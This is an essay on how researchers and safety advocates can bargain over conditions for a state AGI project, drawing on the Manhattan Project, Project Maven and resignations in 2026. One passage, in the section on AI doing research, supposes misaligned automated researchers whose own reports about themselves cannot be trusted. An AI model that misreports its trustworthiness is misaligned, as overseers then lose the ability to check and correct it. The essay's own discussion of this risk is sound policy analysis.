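Staff can be powerful when they act together. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he returned within days. A single state project might leave researchers with no comparable employer to go to. If they became federal employees, who may not strike, a joint refusal to work could also be a crime. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, while supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running.

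A board that refuses the government must also answer to its investors. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, points out that companies recover much of the cost of a model in the few months after its release (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period lasts three months, a 30-day delay uses up a third of it. Officials could therefore hurt an uncooperative company without seizing anything. The Cairo Review suggests that the few cloud companies able to host leading models may become informal regulators. But those companies also want government contracts, so they seem more likely to help officials control a laboratory than to help it resist.

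Allied states have a stronger position in theory. Forethought lists threats they could make, such as cutting off chip-making equipment or banning their citizens from working on American projects, and recommends that they form a coalition before negotiating. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But chips already in American data centres would keep working, and ASML depends on American parts that the US government could withhold in return.

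In July 2025 Senator Blackburn abandoned a compromise on a plan to block state AI laws, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan from a budget bill. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court instead. Judges can act only when someone brings a case, but they can also move quickly. On 26 March 2026, one granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction (thezvi, *AI #162*), 17 days after the company sued the Pentagon.

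### Why the moment matters

A government has reason to accept a condition if it costs less than a refusal would. Let D be the delay the condition causes, L the delay if a group of researchers stays away, and p the government's estimate of the chance that they really would. It should accept if

D < p × L

The table uses invented values of L and sets p at 0.5.

| Stage | Delay if they refuse | Longest delay worth accepting |
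|---|---|---|
| Before the founding law passes | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| After staff, weights and chips have moved | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Once AI does most of the research | 2 weeks | 1 week |

Over time, the government loses less by refusing safety conditions, because it keeps the weights, the chips and the written methods when researchers leave. Their threat to leave also becomes less believable once they have moved house and given up other jobs.

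Advocates would probably have the most leverage between the government's decision to build AGI and the final vote on the project's legislation. Asking for safety conditions very early doesn't work, because a government that does not yet want a project loses nothing if people refuse to join it. After the vote, advocates regain some leverage whenever the project needs a new budget or wants to restart after an accident.

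### The atomic scientists in 1945 and 1946

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. Four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised officials that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. General Groves held the petition until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

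Szilard's petition is dated the day after the first successful bomb test, when the Manhattan Project scientists had almost nothing left to withhold. Secrecy also kept them from appealing to the public. Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and the work went on without him.

The Manhattan Project scientists had more bargaining power after the war. They could speak in public, many were leaving for universities, and the government needed some of them back. Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy. When a House committee held only one day of hearings on the May-Johnson bill, scientists at the project's sites formed associations, opened a Washington office and lobbied legislators and newspapers. One of them, Edward Condon, advised Senator McMahon's committee as it wrote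 a rival bill.

The scientists won the civilian commission described earlier but lost on secrecy, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. They also had help from senators who wanted to take the subject away from the military committees, so the law doesn't reflect the scientists' power alone. Still, they did far better arguing in public about an unfinished law than much the same people had done petitioning in secret about a finished weapon, which had failed.

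### Project Maven

Google signed a contract in September 2017 to help the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. More than 4,600 employees petitioned the company to cancel it, and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost. On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). The protesters cost Google a lot of potential business. Executives had played the contract down as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

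The Pentagon found another supplier, and by December 2019 Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken up the work (AI News, 2019). Palantir's Maven contract, worth up to $480 million when the Pentagon signed it in 2024, now has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). It was already the US military's main AI operating system (Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, 2026).

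The staff protest changed Google's behaviour for longer than it delayed the Pentagon. Google responded by pledging not to develop AI for weapons, and it kept that pledge on its website until February 2025. In 2026, Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 1,000 employees eventually signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead.

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons for the difference. Rivals had accepted similar terms, layoffs had made people nervous, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organize. Some employees did not know about the deal. OpenAI's staff had more success that year, perhaps because customers boycotted ChatGPT at the same time. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon contract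 and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

A state project that had absorbed every leading laboratory could not switch suppliers as easily as the Pentagon did. But its staff would have no other laboratory to join, so it is hard to say which side would gain bargaining power.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and Senator Sanders promised a bill, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

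Coxon did not withhold much by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety, though he feared that racing would lead it to. But he left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent over the next decade (BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

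Earlier researchers had left with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing, because the Hugging Face break-in and AI's advances in mathematics had already made people outside the industry uneasy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that the heads of leading companies were soon calling for a slowdown too. In October, 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Yet the main agreement of those weeks, the White House accord, is not binding. Public alarm can persuade politicians to act, but they still need someone to give them a text.

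On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies (Bengio 2026). He accepts that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough. He also offers them LawZero, his non-profit laboratory, as an alternative. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

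Researchers who resign use up their leverage all at once, and their leaving changes who remains. If 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers would refuse to start an unsafe training run and 80 of them resign now, only 20 will be there to refuse later. Staying and saying nothing also achieves little. Coxon described colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did and simply tried to make their own work safe.

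A third option is for researchers to threaten to leave together unless their employer meets stated terms. They could sign a pledge not to join a state project without a safety authority, and a trusted outsider could keep the names secret until 300 people had signed. Nobody would then have to be the first to sign publicly, which matters after OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October.

### When AI can do the research

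AI that can do research would weaken the staff's bargaining power, because the project could carry on without people who refuse and fewer people would know enough to expose it. Similarly, a coup plot is less likely to be exposed when AI replaces most of the officials it needs.

The effect may already have begun. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that falling headcounts had made it harder to organize the kind of resistance that ended the Maven contract.

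The few people left in a mostly automated project could be hard to replace. If 30 people direct 10,000 automated researchers, losing five of them in a week might stop the work. Officials would also need human experts to judge whether the automated researchers were trustworthy, since they could not rely on a misaligned system's own reports. Safety specialists would therefore keep some leverage for longer than ordinary programmers, provided that officials are worried about misalignment. However, a project with only 30 key staff could choose them for loyalty.

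Researchers would be unwise to save their leverage for a later crisis. They could use it now to win protections that don't depend on them, such as automatic alerts about large training runs and keys held by people outside the project.

### The case for conditional support

The argument for supporting a government project on conditions has four premises:

1. A project is likely whether or not safety advocates support it.
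2. Their support is worth something to the government.
3. They can get the conditions written in time.
4. The conditions will outlast the bargain.

A formal government takeover does not look close, as The Cairo Review argues, so advocates who endorse a project might help create one that would not otherwise exist. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate a US project racing for global dominance as carrying a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. They would rather build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, but they also recommend research on how the people running such a project could recognize that it was too dangerous and change course. Advocates can draft conditions without endorsing a project, and wait to endorse one until the government has clearly decided to go ahead.

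Forethought expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to join a government project or accept its security rules, so their willingness to join should be worth something to the government. Project Maven is a counterexample, because the Pentagon went ahead without Google's engineers. Many researchers are also foreigners, whom a secret project might not admit, and in that case advocates couldn't use their labour to bargain. Public approval from respected safety researchers may be worth more, because officials could cite it in Congress.

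Advocates might have much less time to influence an AGI law than opponents of the War Department's atomic energy bill had. The department's lawyers had a draft before Japan surrendered in 1945. Opponents did not have a rival bill until December, and they succeeded because Congress took until the following summer to decide. In 2001, Congress authorized the use of military force three days after the September 11 attacks.

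The history of bomb custody and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board gives little reason to assume that safety conditions will last. Advocates might lend the project legitimacy by endorsing it, then see the conditions removed two years later while officials still quote the endorsement.

How much this matters depends on whether advocates' support makes the project more likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with a government project that has no safety conditions, 15 per cent with one that has them, and 17 per cent if companies carry on alone. Suppose also that the government adopts conditions only with the advocates' support.

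| | Support raises the chance of a project from 40% to 45% | Support raises it from 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without support | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Risk with support, if the conditions last | 16.1% | 15.8% |
| Risk with support, if they are stripped | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| How likely the conditions must be to last | 7% | 40% |

On these made-up figures, supporting a project that is coming anyway is a good bet even if the conditions will probably fail, but helping to create one is much worse. People who think a project with safety conditions is still riskier than the companies, as Barnett and Scher might, should reject both.

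Advocates can reduce the danger by announcing in advance that they will withdraw their support if the safety authority lacks a quorum for 60 days or a required public report is late. Outsiders can check both conditions. If support depended on a secret rule instead, staff with clearances might not be allowed to say that the rule had changed.

### What to ask for first

If advocates can win only a few conditions, they should start with those that will be hardest to add later. The most important is the safety authority's veto over large training runs, including the rule that work stops if too many of the authority's seats are empty. A president with a project already under way would probably block this veto. Reserved money for alignment can come a little later, because Congress revisits the budget every year.

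If the government refuses to give anyone a veto, the best fallback is probably to require automatic notice of large runs to a congressional committee and a court, and to give staff a legal right to show safety evidence to both. These measures cause almost no delay, so advocates might win them even with weak leverage. They would also help legislators and judges use their own leverage later. If the government grants only these measures, advocates should endorse them and say publicly that the project still lacks a veto.

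Forethought recommends working out detailed designs in advance, in case political opinion shifts suddenly. Advocates could prepare a full bill, a contract clause for companies and a list of qualified people willing to serve on the safety authority. They could also agree on the size of training run that needs approval. Negotiators in a crisis might accept only a paragraph, so it would help to have one ready for the annual defence bill:

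> The project may not begin or continue a training run above the set size without the safety authority's written consent. Its computers must immediately report every such run to the oversight committee and the designated court. No other law overrides this section unless it names this section.
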